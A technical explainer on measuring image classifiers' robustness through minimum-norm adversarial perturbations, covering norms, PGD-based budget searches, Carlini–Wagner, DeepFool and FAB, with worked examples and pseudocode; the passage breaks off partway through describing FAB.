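# Measuring a network's robustness input by input with minimum-norm adversarial examples, and tracking it through training

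## What the smallest label-changing perturbation measures

A neural network classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. A change too small for a person to notice can alter that label, and researchers call an input changed in this way an adversarial example. One measure of a network's robustness at a given input is the size of the smallest change that gives the input another label. The label stays the same for every input closer than this distance, so when the distance is small, a slight change in the right direction is enough to alter the label. Each input has its own distance, so a test set of 10,000 images yields 10,000 distances, and researchers can repeat the measurement on copies of the network saved during training.

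Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed the search in this form in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on photographs, they looked for the image closest to a given one that the network would put in another, chosen class. On every network they studied, they found such images very close to every sample they tried. For one small digit network, perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, with pixel values from 0 to 1) brought accuracy down to zero, while random noise of size 0.3, more than five times as large, caused errors on only 5% of the images. The size of the smallest perturbation therefore measures the distance to a label change in the worst direction, and a network can withstand heavy random noise even when these distances are short.

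### Scores, the decision boundary and norms

For each input, the network computes one score, or logit, per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores are equal, so a tiny change to the input can change the label. Inputs also have a valid range. Pixel values usually run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a perturbation that pushes a pixel to 1.2 does not produce a valid image.

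A perturbation δ is a list of numbers, one for each input value, that someone adds to the input x. A norm is a rule that turns this list into a single size. Take δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4):

- ℓ0 counts the changed values, which gives 2 (strictly this is no norm, since doubling δ leaves it the same);
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, which gives 0.7;
- ℓ2 is straight-line length, which gives 0.5;
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, which gives 0.4.

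*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) develops attacks for the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and ℓ∞ has since become the most common choice for images. The choice of norm depends on which changes matter for the data, since there is no mathematical reason to prefer one.

### The minimum distance

The minimum distance of an input x is the norm of the smallest δ that meets two conditions: x + δ lies in the valid range, and the network gives x + δ a different label from x. In symbols, for an image with n pixels,

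d(x) = min ‖δ‖ subject to x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ and label(x + δ) ≠ label(x).

Szegedy and colleagues fixed the new label in advance, whereas the definition here allows any other label. This amounts to solving their problem for every other class and keeping the smallest result. The scores tie exactly on the boundary and the label changes only just beyond it, so d(x) is, strictly speaking, a limit that the sizes of label-changing perturbations approach.

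The literature has two rules for measuring the distance of an input that the network already misclassifies. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) measures the smallest perturbation that makes some other class score at least as high as the true one. A misclassified input already meets this condition, so its distance is zero. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measures the smallest perturbation that changes the network's predicted label, whether or not that label is correct, so a misclassified input has a positive distance.

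The number of images that count as robust depends on whether distance is measured against the true label or the predicted label. Suppose a network misclassifies ten of 100 images, and 60 of the correctly classified images and eight of the misclassified ones lie further than some ε from a change of label. Measured against the true label, 60 images are robust at ε, and this share is the robust accuracy. Measured against the predicted label, 68 are. In the extreme case, a network that gives every input the same label has an infinite distance to a change of predicted label at every input, although it has learned nothing. Every distance quoted from here on therefore needs a note of which label it was measured against.

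### A linear classifier, worked through

For a linear classifier, the minimum distance has an exact formula. With two classes, we need only the difference between their scores, f(x) = w·x + b, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Ignoring the valid range for now, let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 2). Then f(x) = 9 + 8 − 5 = 12, and the decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. A perturbation reaches that line when it lowers f by 12.

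The size of the smallest label-changing perturbation depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞, both values can change by the full amount, so a perturbation of size 1 lowers the score by up to 3 + 4 = 7, and the distance is 12/7 ≈ 1.71. Under ℓ1, the size is the sum of the two changes, so the most effective perturbation changes only the value with the larger weight. This lowers the score by 4 per unit, and the distance is 12/4 = 3. Under ℓ2, the most effective perturbation is parallel to w, which has length √(9 + 16) = 5. This lowers the score by 5 per unit, and the distance is 12/5 = 2.4.

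| Norm minimised | Smallest perturbation | Its ℓ1 size | Its ℓ2 size | Its ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0, −3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ℓ2 | (−1.44, −1.92) | 3.36 | 2.4 | 1.92 |
| ℓ∞ | (−1.71, −1.71) | 3.43 | 2.42 | 1.71 |

The divisors 7, 4 and 5 are the ℓ1, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of w. Each is the dual of the norm that measures δ, so it equals the largest change in score that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. In general, the dual of ℓp is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q ‖δ‖p, then gives the distance as |f(x)| / ‖w‖q, which is the rule that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use. With more than two classes, the distance to each rival class is the gap between the two scores divided by the dual norm of the difference between the two weight vectors, and the smallest of these is the distance to the nearest class. The runner-up in score need not be the nearest class. A rival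 that trails by 3 with a weight difference of norm 3 is at distance 1, while one that trails by 2 with a weight difference of norm 1 is at distance 2.

A distance in one norm can't be converted into a distance in another, and different norms can even rank two classifiers differently. A second linear classifier, with w = (5, 0) and the same score of 12 as the example, has a distance of 2.4 in all three norms. It is as robust as the example by ℓ2, more robust by ℓ∞ (2.4 against 1.71), and less robust by ℓ1 (2.4 against 3). The possible discrepancy grows with the size of the input, because the ℓ2 size of a perturbation to an input with n components can be anything from its ℓ∞ size up to √n times that, a factor of 28 for a digit image of 784 pixels.

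The valid input range also affects the distance. Suppose the inputs in the example cannot be negative. The smallest ℓ1 perturbation leads to (3, −1), which is out of bounds. The smallest valid one lowers the second value by 2 and the first by 4/3, so the distance rises from 3 to 3.33. Under ℓ0, the distance rises from 1 to 2, because changing either value alone would make it negative before the score reached zero.

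### Why deep networks give only bounds

Many deep networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so the network is piecewise linear. The formula above is exact as long as no unit switches on or off, but the nearest decision boundary may lie many pieces away, and a network with m units has up to 2ᵐ on–off patterns to consider.

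One can still apply the linear formula by using the gradients of the scores at the input in place of the weights. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) compared the result with distances found by direct numerical search, using a 12-layer network with smooth activations trained to distinguish ships from planes. The formula gave about half the distance for inputs within 0.01 of the boundary, and underestimated it for inputs further away, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more. The search was not guaranteed to find the closest point either, although several optimisation programs almost always found the same one.

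A fast method that is always exact probably does not exist. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. One such problem is deciding whether a perturbation of ℓ∞ size at most ε can make another class's score equal the original class's score. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof translates logical formulas into networks. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input near 0 or 1. Each clause "q₁ or q₂ or q₃" becomes the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The sum of these expressions can reach the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies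 the whole formula, so a fast exact method for networks would also quickly decide whether such a formula can be satisfied, a famously hard problem in logic.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in this proof, so the result stands. They also showed that the problem is just as hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and layers only four units wide. Approximation is also hard. According to Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the ℓ1 distance within a factor of about ln n, for a network with n neurons, unless P = NP. These results concern the worst case, and distances can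 be computed exactly for small networks. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) computes ℓ∞ distances by giving each ReLU an on–off variable and solving an optimisation problem for each other class.

For larger networks, one can bound the minimum distance from above and below. An attack is an algorithm that searches for a label-changing perturbation. The size of any perturbation it finds is an upper bound, but if it finds none, one may still exist. A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the label, and programs called verifiers produce such proofs. Katz and colleagues obtained both bounds for an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs. At one input, their program found a label-changing perturbation of ℓ∞ size at most 0.05 and proved that none exists up to 0.025, so the minimum distance lies between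 the two. At another input, it proved that no perturbation up to 0.1 changes the label, which took 14,560 seconds.

A valid lower bound on the smallest label-changing perturbation can be too small to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues bounded how much each layer can stretch a perturbation, and the product of these bounds limits how fast the scores can change. For the eight weight layers of their photograph network, the product is roughly 790,000, so the guarantee covers only perturbations hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the gap between the scores.

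### From single inputs to a data set

The norm of the smallest label-changing perturbation that an attack found is an estimated distance that can make a network look more robust than it is, but never less. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) made clear how much this matters when they turned distances into statistics in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. They call the minimum ℓ∞ distance at one input, measured against the predicted label, its pointwise robustness. Over many inputs, they compute the adversarial frequency, which is the share of inputs whose distance is at most a chosen ε, and the adversarial severity, which is the average distance among those inputs alone and is smaller for a worse network.

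They measured a digit classifier, which had 99.08% accuracy, using ε = 20 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. The search method of Szegedy and colleagues gave an adversarial frequency of 1.32%, while their own method gave 7.15% for the same network. Severity rose from 11.9 to 12.4, as if the network had become more robust, presumably because the better search added inputs whose adversarial distances were close to the threshold. Severity is therefore a poor number to compare on its own. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) also defines it differently, as the average distance over all inputs, with no ε. Plotting adversarial frequency against ε avoids the choice of a single threshold.

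### The logit margin is not a distance

The score of 12 in the linear example is a logit margin, which is the score of the given class minus the highest other score at the network's output. Computing it takes only one pass through the network, but it is not a reliable substitute for a distance in input space. Multiplying w and b by ten raises the margin to 120, while the boundary is still the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5 and the ℓ2 distance is still 2.4. Croce and Hein note that the same holds for any classifier, since multiplying all scores by a positive constant changes no decision. The margin at an input can therefore double between two points in training without the boundary moving.

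Within one network, the logit margin can still rank inputs usefully by robustness. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) estimated ℓ∞ distances for 10,000 test images on a range of networks trained to resist attacks, and compared them with the margins. The two correlated strongly in most of the networks, at up to 0.86, but clearly less in two. They also proved that a cut-off on the margin can separate robust from non-robust inputs perfectly at every ε only if margin and distance rank the inputs identically. Checking whether the two rankings nearly match in a given network requires measuring the distances first.

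### Changes that a norm does not capture

A norm compares two images pixel by pixel, so it can assign a large size to a change that people would hardly notice. For example, shifting a black-and-white drawing sideways by one pixel flips pixels along its edges between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ size of that change is 1, the largest that the valid range allows. Rotations and lighting changes raise the same problem, and a large minimum distance does not guarantee that a network is robust to them. Some researchers therefore replace the norm with another set of allowed changes, such as rotations of the input, or look for the smallest geometric transformation that alters the label.

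A longer distance is not always better. Bastani and colleagues ignore perturbations above ε because they are concerned with changes too small to affect how a person would classify the image. A large enough perturbation turns a 3 into an 8, and a network that still classifies the image as a 3 is wrong, even though its distance at that input has grown.

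## Raising the perturbation budget until the label changes

One way to estimate an input's minimum distance is to run an attack that looks for a misclassification within a budget ε, and to repeat it with larger budgets until the label changes. The size of the first successful perturbation is the estimate. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which raises the network's loss in small steps while keeping the perturbation within the budget.

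### How PGD works

The loss L is a number that grows as the network's scores turn against the label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of PGD under ℓ∞ as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the budget. A full run has five parts:

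1. Start: add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel of x.
2. Gradient step: compute the gradient and move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Projection: return any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value, and keep all pixels between 0 and 1. With an original value of 0.50 and ε = 0.03, a pixel at 0.535 goes back to 0.53.
4. Repetition: do steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, and check the label after each.
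5. Restart: if the label has not changed, begin again from a new random point.

Under ℓ2, the gradient step has a fixed length and follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. The projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

The step size has to suit the budget. For digit images (MNIST) with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01. The same step would be too large at ε = 1/255 ≈ 0.004, where the allowed range for a pixel is 0.008 wide and each step would move the pixel from one end to the other. It would be too small at ε = 0.5, where the range is 1.0 wide and 40 steps cover 0.4. When Mądry and colleagues varied ε, they therefore took 100 steps of 2.5ε/100. These steps add up to 2.5ε, more than the width of the range (2ε), so PGD can reach the edge of the budget from any starting point and still move along it. With 40 steps, the same rule gives a step of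 1/255 at ε = 16/255 and a sixteenth of that at ε = 1/255.

Restarts and extra steps both find some adversarial examples that a single short run misses. On a digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on perturbed images, accuracy at ε = 0.3 was 93.2% under one run of 40 steps and 91.8% under one run of 100. With 20 restarts, it was 90.4% for 40 steps and 89.3% for 100. The strongest of these attacks therefore fooled the network on nearly four more images per hundred than the weakest. More restarts may add little, because when they ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five images from each data set, the final loss values lay close together with no outliers. They acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

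### Two searches over ε

The simplest search tries each budget in turn. In the pseudocode below, budgets are whole multiples of 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, and K is the largest multiple tried. PGD returns the smallest label-changing perturbation it found during the run, or nothing if it found none.

```
SCAN(x, y, K)
    if label(x) ≠ y: return 0
    for k = 1, 2, ..., K:
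        δ = PGD(x, y, budget = k/255)
        if δ exists: return size of δ
    return "no success up to K/255"
```

The alternative doubles the budget until PGD succeeds, then halves the interval between the last failure and the success.

```
DOUBLE_THEN_BISECT(x, y, K)
    if label(x) ≠ y: return 0
    low = 0, high = 1
    loop:
        δ = PGD(x, y, budget = high/255)
        if δ exists: best = δ, leave the loop
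        if high = K: return "no success up to K/255"
        low = high, high = min(2 × high, K)
    while high − low > 1:
        mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
        δ = PGD(x, y, budget = mid/255)
        if δ exists: high = mid, best = smaller of best and δ
        else: low = mid
    return size of best
```

Here y is the true label. To measure against the predicted label, set y to the network's own label for x.

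For the linear classifier from the previous section, with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and input (3, 2), the exact ℓ∞ distance is 12/7 ≈ 1.71. If a scan tries budgets of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, PGD ends at (1.5, 0.5) for the budget of 1.5, where the score is still positive at 1.5. For the budget of 2, it ends at (1, 0), where the score is −2, so the scan records a distance of 2. Even with a perfect attack, the recorded distance can exceed the true one by up to one increment.

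### What the search costs

Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so the number of steps is a fair measure of compute. The table assumes 40-step PGD, a maximum budget of 16/255 and a resolution of 1/255. It also assumes that PGD fails at every budget below some threshold and succeeds at every budget above it. The middle column shows plain bisection, which tests the maximum budget first and then repeatedly halves the interval from 0 to 16/255.

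| First budget at which PGD succeeds | Scan | Ceiling check, then bisection | Doubling, then bisection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40 steps | 200 steps | 40 steps |
| 2/255 | 80 | 200 | 80 |
| 4/255 | 160 | 200 | 160 |
| 8/255 | 320 | 200 | 240 |
| 16/255 | 640 | 200 | 320 |
| none up to 16/255 | 640 | 40 | 200 |

A scan takes fewer steps on a fragile network than on a robust one. It needs only 80 steps for an input that flips at 2/255, but it can need as many as 16 runs, or 640 steps. Bisection needs five runs, or 200 steps, for any input that flips at the ceiling. The guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a binary search for each input to plot accuracy against ε, since this takes less computation than a separate attack at every budget. PGD usually processes many images at once, so searching this way requires software that accepts a different ε for each image in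 the batch.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared fixed-budget attacks, run inside a search over ε, with attacks that minimise the perturbation directly. It allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per input and scored it on a scale where 100 means that it always matched the smallest perturbation found by any attack. On CIFAR-10, the four best ℓ∞ attacks were all fixed-budget attacks. Two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size led with 97.6 and 97.5. The best direct method scored 90.8 in less than half the running time.

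When the number of passes is fixed, each extra restart leaves fewer passes for trying smaller budgets. One software library's version of the self-adjusting PGD used five random starts per budget where the original used one. It ran out of passes before trying the smaller budgets, and its ℓ1 score on CIFAR-10 was about 26, compared with 90.9 for the original.

### Where bisection goes wrong

Every perturbation of size at most 4/255 is also a perturbation of size at most 8/255, so an adversarial example within the smaller budget is also within the larger one. Existence is therefore monotone in ε, with adversarial examples at every budget above the minimum distance and none below it. Bisection relies on this property when it discards all smaller budgets after failing to find an adversarial example at 8/255.

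An attack can find an adversarial example at one ε and fail to find one at a larger ε. Suppose an input has a single pixel of value 0.40, and the network changes its label only for values between 0.42 and 0.45. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves each pixel by the full ε in one step. If ε = 0.03, an upward step gives 0.43, which changes the label. At ε = 0.06, the step gives 0.46 and the label stays the same, so FGSM misses the adversarial example at 0.43 even though it is still within the budget.

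PGD is less prone to this because it takes many smaller steps. But a larger budget lets it start from random points farther from x, lengthens its steps if α scales with ε, and adds places where the loss peaks without a change of label. Mądry and colleagues noticed that larger adversarial perturbations line up less well with the gradient at the original image. A larger budget can therefore lead the attack to a very different point.

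Suppose PGD succeeds at budgets of 3 to 6 and 11 to 16 (in units of 1/255) and fails at all others. Plain bisection succeeds at 16, fails at 8, succeeds at 12, fails at 10 and succeeds at 11. It reports 11/255, while a scan would have stopped at 3/255. If PGD had also failed at 16, bisection would have reported no success after a single run. Doubling is safer in this case, since it fails at 1 and 2, succeeds at 4 and then succeeds at 3.

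In published results, attacks have clearly failed at large budgets. Mądry and colleagues cite an evaluation with FGSM alone that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, even though an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. On their own digit network, PGD under ℓ2 found no adversarial examples even at budgets such as 4.5, where the perturbations were large enough to change what the image shows. An attack that uses only the network's predicted labels, not its gradients, did much better. This suggests that the gradients had become useless to PGD (gradient masking), a problem that raising ε further does not fix.

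In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), which tests models for medical images, the average success rate of attacks with full access to the model stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% for convolutional networks as ε rose from 2/255 to 32/255. This may mean that nearly every input the attacks could flip had already flipped at 2/255, but the remaining 6% are suspicious, because a budget sixteen times larger ought to flip more of them. An average can also stay flat while some inputs flip and others flip back.

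### Guarding against failed runs

Every label-changing perturbation gives an upper bound on the minimum distance, so the search should keep the smallest one found across all budgets, restarts and steps within a run. Cinà and colleagues found that many attack programs return only the last point they reach, which is not necessarily the best. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule across attacks, taking the smallest distance that any attack found for each input.

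A failure is less reliable than a success, so a few restarts before raising the lower end of the interval make a false failure less likely. Reusing earlier perturbations as starting points also helps. When the budget rises, PGD can continue from the last point of the failed run, which is still within the budget. When the budget falls, one can project the successful perturbation into the smaller budget and start from the result, which often lies near the decision boundary. At least one other start should be random, since a run that begins where an earlier one stopped may get stuck in the same place. Finally, a short scan below the reported value takes little compute and can catch mistakes. In the example above, runs at 5/255 and 3/255 would have revealed the error.

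### Shrinking a perturbation along its own direction

PGD is designed to maximize the loss within the budget, so it often uses the whole budget even when a smaller perturbation would change the label. Once a perturbation δ has changed the label, one can shorten it to tδ, with t between 0 and 1, and test x + tδ for smaller values of t until the label is about to change back. This needs only forward passes. The perturbed input also stays in the valid range, because each pixel lies between its original value and its value under the full perturbation. In the linear example, the perturbation (−2, −2) shrinks to (−1.71, −1.71), which is the exact minimum, so the coarse grid of budgets no longer affects the result.

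Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used such a line search in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* to measure the distance to the decision boundary in a given direction. For a digit-classification network, they found the direction with a single gradient step of ℓ2 length 5, then moved outwards from the image in increments of 0.05 until the label changed. The average distance was 1.64, so the length of the original step would have overstated it about threefold. The boundary may be closer in other directions, so 1.64 is only an upper bound on the average minimum distance.

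The line from x to x + δ can cross the boundary more than once. A scan outwards from x finds the first crossing, unless it steps over a very narrow region. Bisection may find a later crossing, but it is much faster, because ten halvings locate a crossing to within about a thousandth of the length of δ.

Combining the line search with the search over budgets reduces the number of attack runs. If an attack succeeds at 16/255 and the line search shrinks the perturbation to 6.4/255, the next budget to test is about 3/255 instead of 8/255.

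### The adaptive-norm search

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, reduce the search to a single PGD run per input. They needed a fast estimate because their training method, which tries to increase each training image's distance, measures that distance again and again. Their adaptive-norm PGD works as follows:

1. Run PGD at a starting budget, and call the result δ₁ whether or not it changes the label.
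2. Keep only the direction of δ₁.
3. If δ₁ changed the label, bisect along that direction between 0 and the size of δ₁. If it did not, bisect between the size of δ₁ and a maximum length.
4. Return the perturbation at the crossing point.

For digit images, this takes 40 PGD steps and ten halvings, whereas a full bisection over ε takes 200 steps. For CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues used ten PGD steps. The step size is 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, following Mądry and colleagues.

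The method's weakness is that PGD chooses a direction for the starting budget, and the best direction at one budget may not be the best at another. After the first pass through the training data, Ding and colleagues therefore start each image at the distance they found for it in the previous pass. If the network has changed little since then, PGD searches at about the right size. Someone measuring a single finished network has no earlier distance to start from, but can run the procedure twice and use the first result as the starting budget for the second run.

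Ding and colleagues bisect on a smoothed loss rather than on the label. The loss is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the rival scores, minus the score of the given class. It reaches zero at or before the point where the label changes. With ten classes, the given class can still lead its closest rival by up to ln 9 ≈ 2.2 when the loss reaches zero. The perturbation returned may therefore leave the label unchanged, so its size is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the minimum distance. Anyone using this search for measurement should bisect on the label itself, which restores the guarantee.

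### Inputs that never flip below the ceiling

The search needs a maximum budget, which affects how many inputs end up without a measured distance. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, raise the perturbation size through the full input range, or until accuracy falls below chance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* uses a large maximum to test the attack, since every attack should eventually succeed with no limit on size, and one that does not is probably being used incorrectly. For ℓ∞, a budget of 0.5 is enough for this test because it can turn any image uniformly grey. Every input therefore has an adversarial example within that budget, unless its label is the one the network gives to grey.

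A lower ceiling saves computation, and the guide allows it as long as the evaluator states the threshold. If an input's label does not change at or below 16/255, its value is censored, meaning only that its estimated distance would have been above 16/255 had the search continued. The true minimum distance could still be smaller. The record for that input should hold the ceiling and a flag that marks the value as censored.

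Dropping the censored inputs biases the mean downwards, because they are the ones with the largest estimated distances. Suppose that ten inputs have estimated distances of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 30, in units of 1/255. Their mean is 10. With a ceiling of 16, the last two are censored, and the mean of the other eight is 6.25. If the distance of 12 then rises to 18 and nothing else changes, the network has become more robust, but a third input drops out and the mean of the remaining seven falls to 5.4. The adversarial severity of Bastani and colleagues has the same defect.

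Replacing each censored value with the ceiling gives a mean of 8.2 before the improvement and 8.6 after it. Both are too low, but they correctly show an increase, and one can report them as "at least 8.2" and "at least 8.6". The median needs no such replacement as long as fewer than half the inputs are censored. Here it is 7 before and after the improvement, the same as it would be without a ceiling.

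Software can also record a failed search as a distance of zero. Ding and colleagues treat a failure as a very large perturbation, but they note that another program returns the original image instead. A script that computes the distance between the original and returned images would then record zero, so the network's most robust inputs would appear to be its most fragile.

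## Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation directly

A search over ε has to run PGD repeatedly because each run tests only one value of ε. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, without fixing ε, and returns one estimated distance per input.

Searching for the smallest perturbation is harder than PGD's task because the search must enforce a change of label. The perturbations of size at most ε form a simple shape, such as a ball or a cube, so PGD can always project back into it. The inputs with a different label form a region with no such description, and Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) note in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that a simple projection cannot enforce the label change. Attacks instead add a penalty for keeping the label, treat the nearby decision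 boundary as flat, or let the budget rise and fall within a single run.

### A penalty for keeping the label

Szegedy and colleagues already minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a loss. The best-known attack of this kind is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. With m for the logit margin of the original label, the ℓ2 version minimises

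‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m(x + δ), −κ).

The constant κ sets how confidently the network must misclassify the result. Distance measurements use κ = 0, so the penalty reaches zero at the point where the label changes. The attack also keeps each pixel between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh w + 1) and optimising w, which can be any real number.

The linear classifier from the first section shows the effect of c. At (3, 2), the margin is 12 and the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 2.4. Moving a distance t straight towards the boundary lowers the margin by 5t, so the attack minimises t² + c(12 − 5t) as long as the label is unchanged. For c below 0.96, the minimum is at t = 2.5c, which is short of the boundary. With c = 0.5, for example, the attack stops at 1.25. For any c of at least 0.96, the minimum is at the correct distance, 2.4.

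Any large c would therefore work in theory, but in practice the attack moves in steps, and a large c can make it overshoot the boundary. With c = 10 and a step size of 0.01, a step from just inside the boundary overshoots by almost 0.5, and the norm term then brings the point back by only about 0.05 per step. A short run can end before the point has returned. The right c also depends on the scale of the scores. If all scores are ten times larger, the threshold for c falls from 0.96 to 0.096.

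The attack therefore searches for c separately for each image, raising it when a run fails to change the label and lowering it when a run succeeds. On digit images, Rony and colleagues found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and that adversarially trained networks often needed larger values. The attack usually tries nine values of c, with up to 10,000 steps for each. With these settings, it took about 54,000 gradient computations on digit images and more than 35 hours for 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

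Other norms need changes to the method. Under ℓ∞, only the largest change counts towards the norm, so the norm's gradient is zero for all the others. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, describes this difficulty. For ℓ0, the attack runs the ℓ2 version repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that matter least, until too few remain unfrozen for it to succeed.

The Carlini–Wagner attacks are now too slow for routine measurement, but they showed that weak attacks can make a network look much more robust than it is. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The Carlini–Wagner attacks succeeded against distilled networks on every image.

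### The one-step linear estimate

The cheapest approximation to the minimum distance applies the formula for linear classifiers once, at the original input:

estimated distance ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖q,

where ‖·‖q is again the dual norm. This takes one forward and one backward pass if the runner-up is the only rival considered. Unlike the logit margin alone, the estimate does not change when all scores are multiplied by a constant, since the margin and its gradient grow by the same factor.

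The estimate can be wrong if the runner-up class is not the one with the nearest decision boundary, if the valid input range restricts the perturbation, or if the gradient changes between the input and the boundary. Two invented networks, each with one unbounded input value, show the effect of a changing gradient.

| Invented network | Margin after a change of δ | Margin at δ = 0 | Gradient size at δ = 0 | One-step estimate | True distance |
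|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 − (1 + δ)² | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B | (3 − δ)² − 1 | 8 | 6 | 1.33 | 2 |

In network A, the gradient doubles from 2 to 4 on the way to the boundary, so the one-step estimate is too large. In network B, the gradient shrinks from 6 to 2, so the estimate is too small. The one-step estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the minimum distance, and the comparison by Yousefzadeh and O'Leary showed that its errors can be large.

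The estimate is worst where the scores are nearly flat around the input, because the gradient there is close to zero and the estimate becomes very large even if the boundary is close. It is useful as a starting point for a longer attack or as a quick first look at many inputs, but it isn't reliable enough to report as a distance without checking it against an attack that changes the label.

### Repeating the linear step: DeepFool and FAB

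DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, recomputes the linear estimate after every step. With two classes and a score difference f, whose sign decides the label, step i adds

rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²

to the current point xᵢ. This is the shortest ℓ2 step to the place where the linear approximation puts the boundary. With more classes, DeepFool applies the multi-class linear formula, with differences between gradients in place of differences between weights, and steps towards the nearest boundary. For ℓ∞, it divides by the ℓ1 norm instead and moves every pixel by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient difference.

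DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes. The steps often converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool then multiplies the total perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02. In network B, the first three steps are 1.33, 0.53 and 0.13, which add up to 1.992, just short of the true distance of 2. Multiplying by 1.02 gives 2.03, which changes the label.

DeepFool overestimates the distance in network A because it stops at the first success. Its first step has length 1.5 and already changes the label, so it returns 1.53, when the true distance is 1. With more than one input value, DeepFool can also err because each step takes the shortest route from the current point, regardless of how far that point has moved from the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the method is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but they believed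 its results were good approximations.

Later tests support this belief only for some networks. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, Rony and colleagues obtained a median ℓ2 distance of 0.150 with DeepFool in about 25 gradient computations, compared with 0.133 for their own attack in 100. On the digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on perturbed images, DeepFool's median was 5.29, while the smallest perturbation found by three attacks for each input had a median of 1.83. At ε = 1.5, that network's accuracy was 93.1% against DeepFool alone and 67.3% against the three attacks together. The problem can also occur with standard training. On a larger CIFAR-10 network trained that way, DeepFool's median was about three times that of the other attacks.

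The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) of Croce and Hein adds a pull back towards the original input. At each step, it computes the linear approximation of the nearest boundary and projects two points onto it: the current point and the original input. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections. The weight on the original input's projection is

α = min(a / (a + b), α_max),

where a is the current point's distance to the approximate boundary and b is the original input's distance to it. When the current point is very close to the boundary, α is small, because the approximation is reliable there and may be poor near the original input.

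In an invented example, the original input is (0, 0), the current point is (3, 2), and the approximate boundary is the line where the first value equals 4. The original input projects to (4, 0) and the current point to (4, 2). With a = 1 and b = 4, the ratio is 0.2, which is capped at α_max = 0.1. The next point is therefore (4, 1.8), at a distance of 4.39 from the original input. Without the pull, it would be (4, 2), at a distance of 4.47. The true minimum distance is 4.

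A full FAB run has four further parts:

- Extrapolation: each step goes slightly past the approximate boundary, so that the label changes sooner.
- Backward step: after a success, FAB moves 10% of the way back to the original input and continues from there. In the example, (4, 1.8) becomes (3.6, 1.62), and the next round brings the distance down to 4.26.
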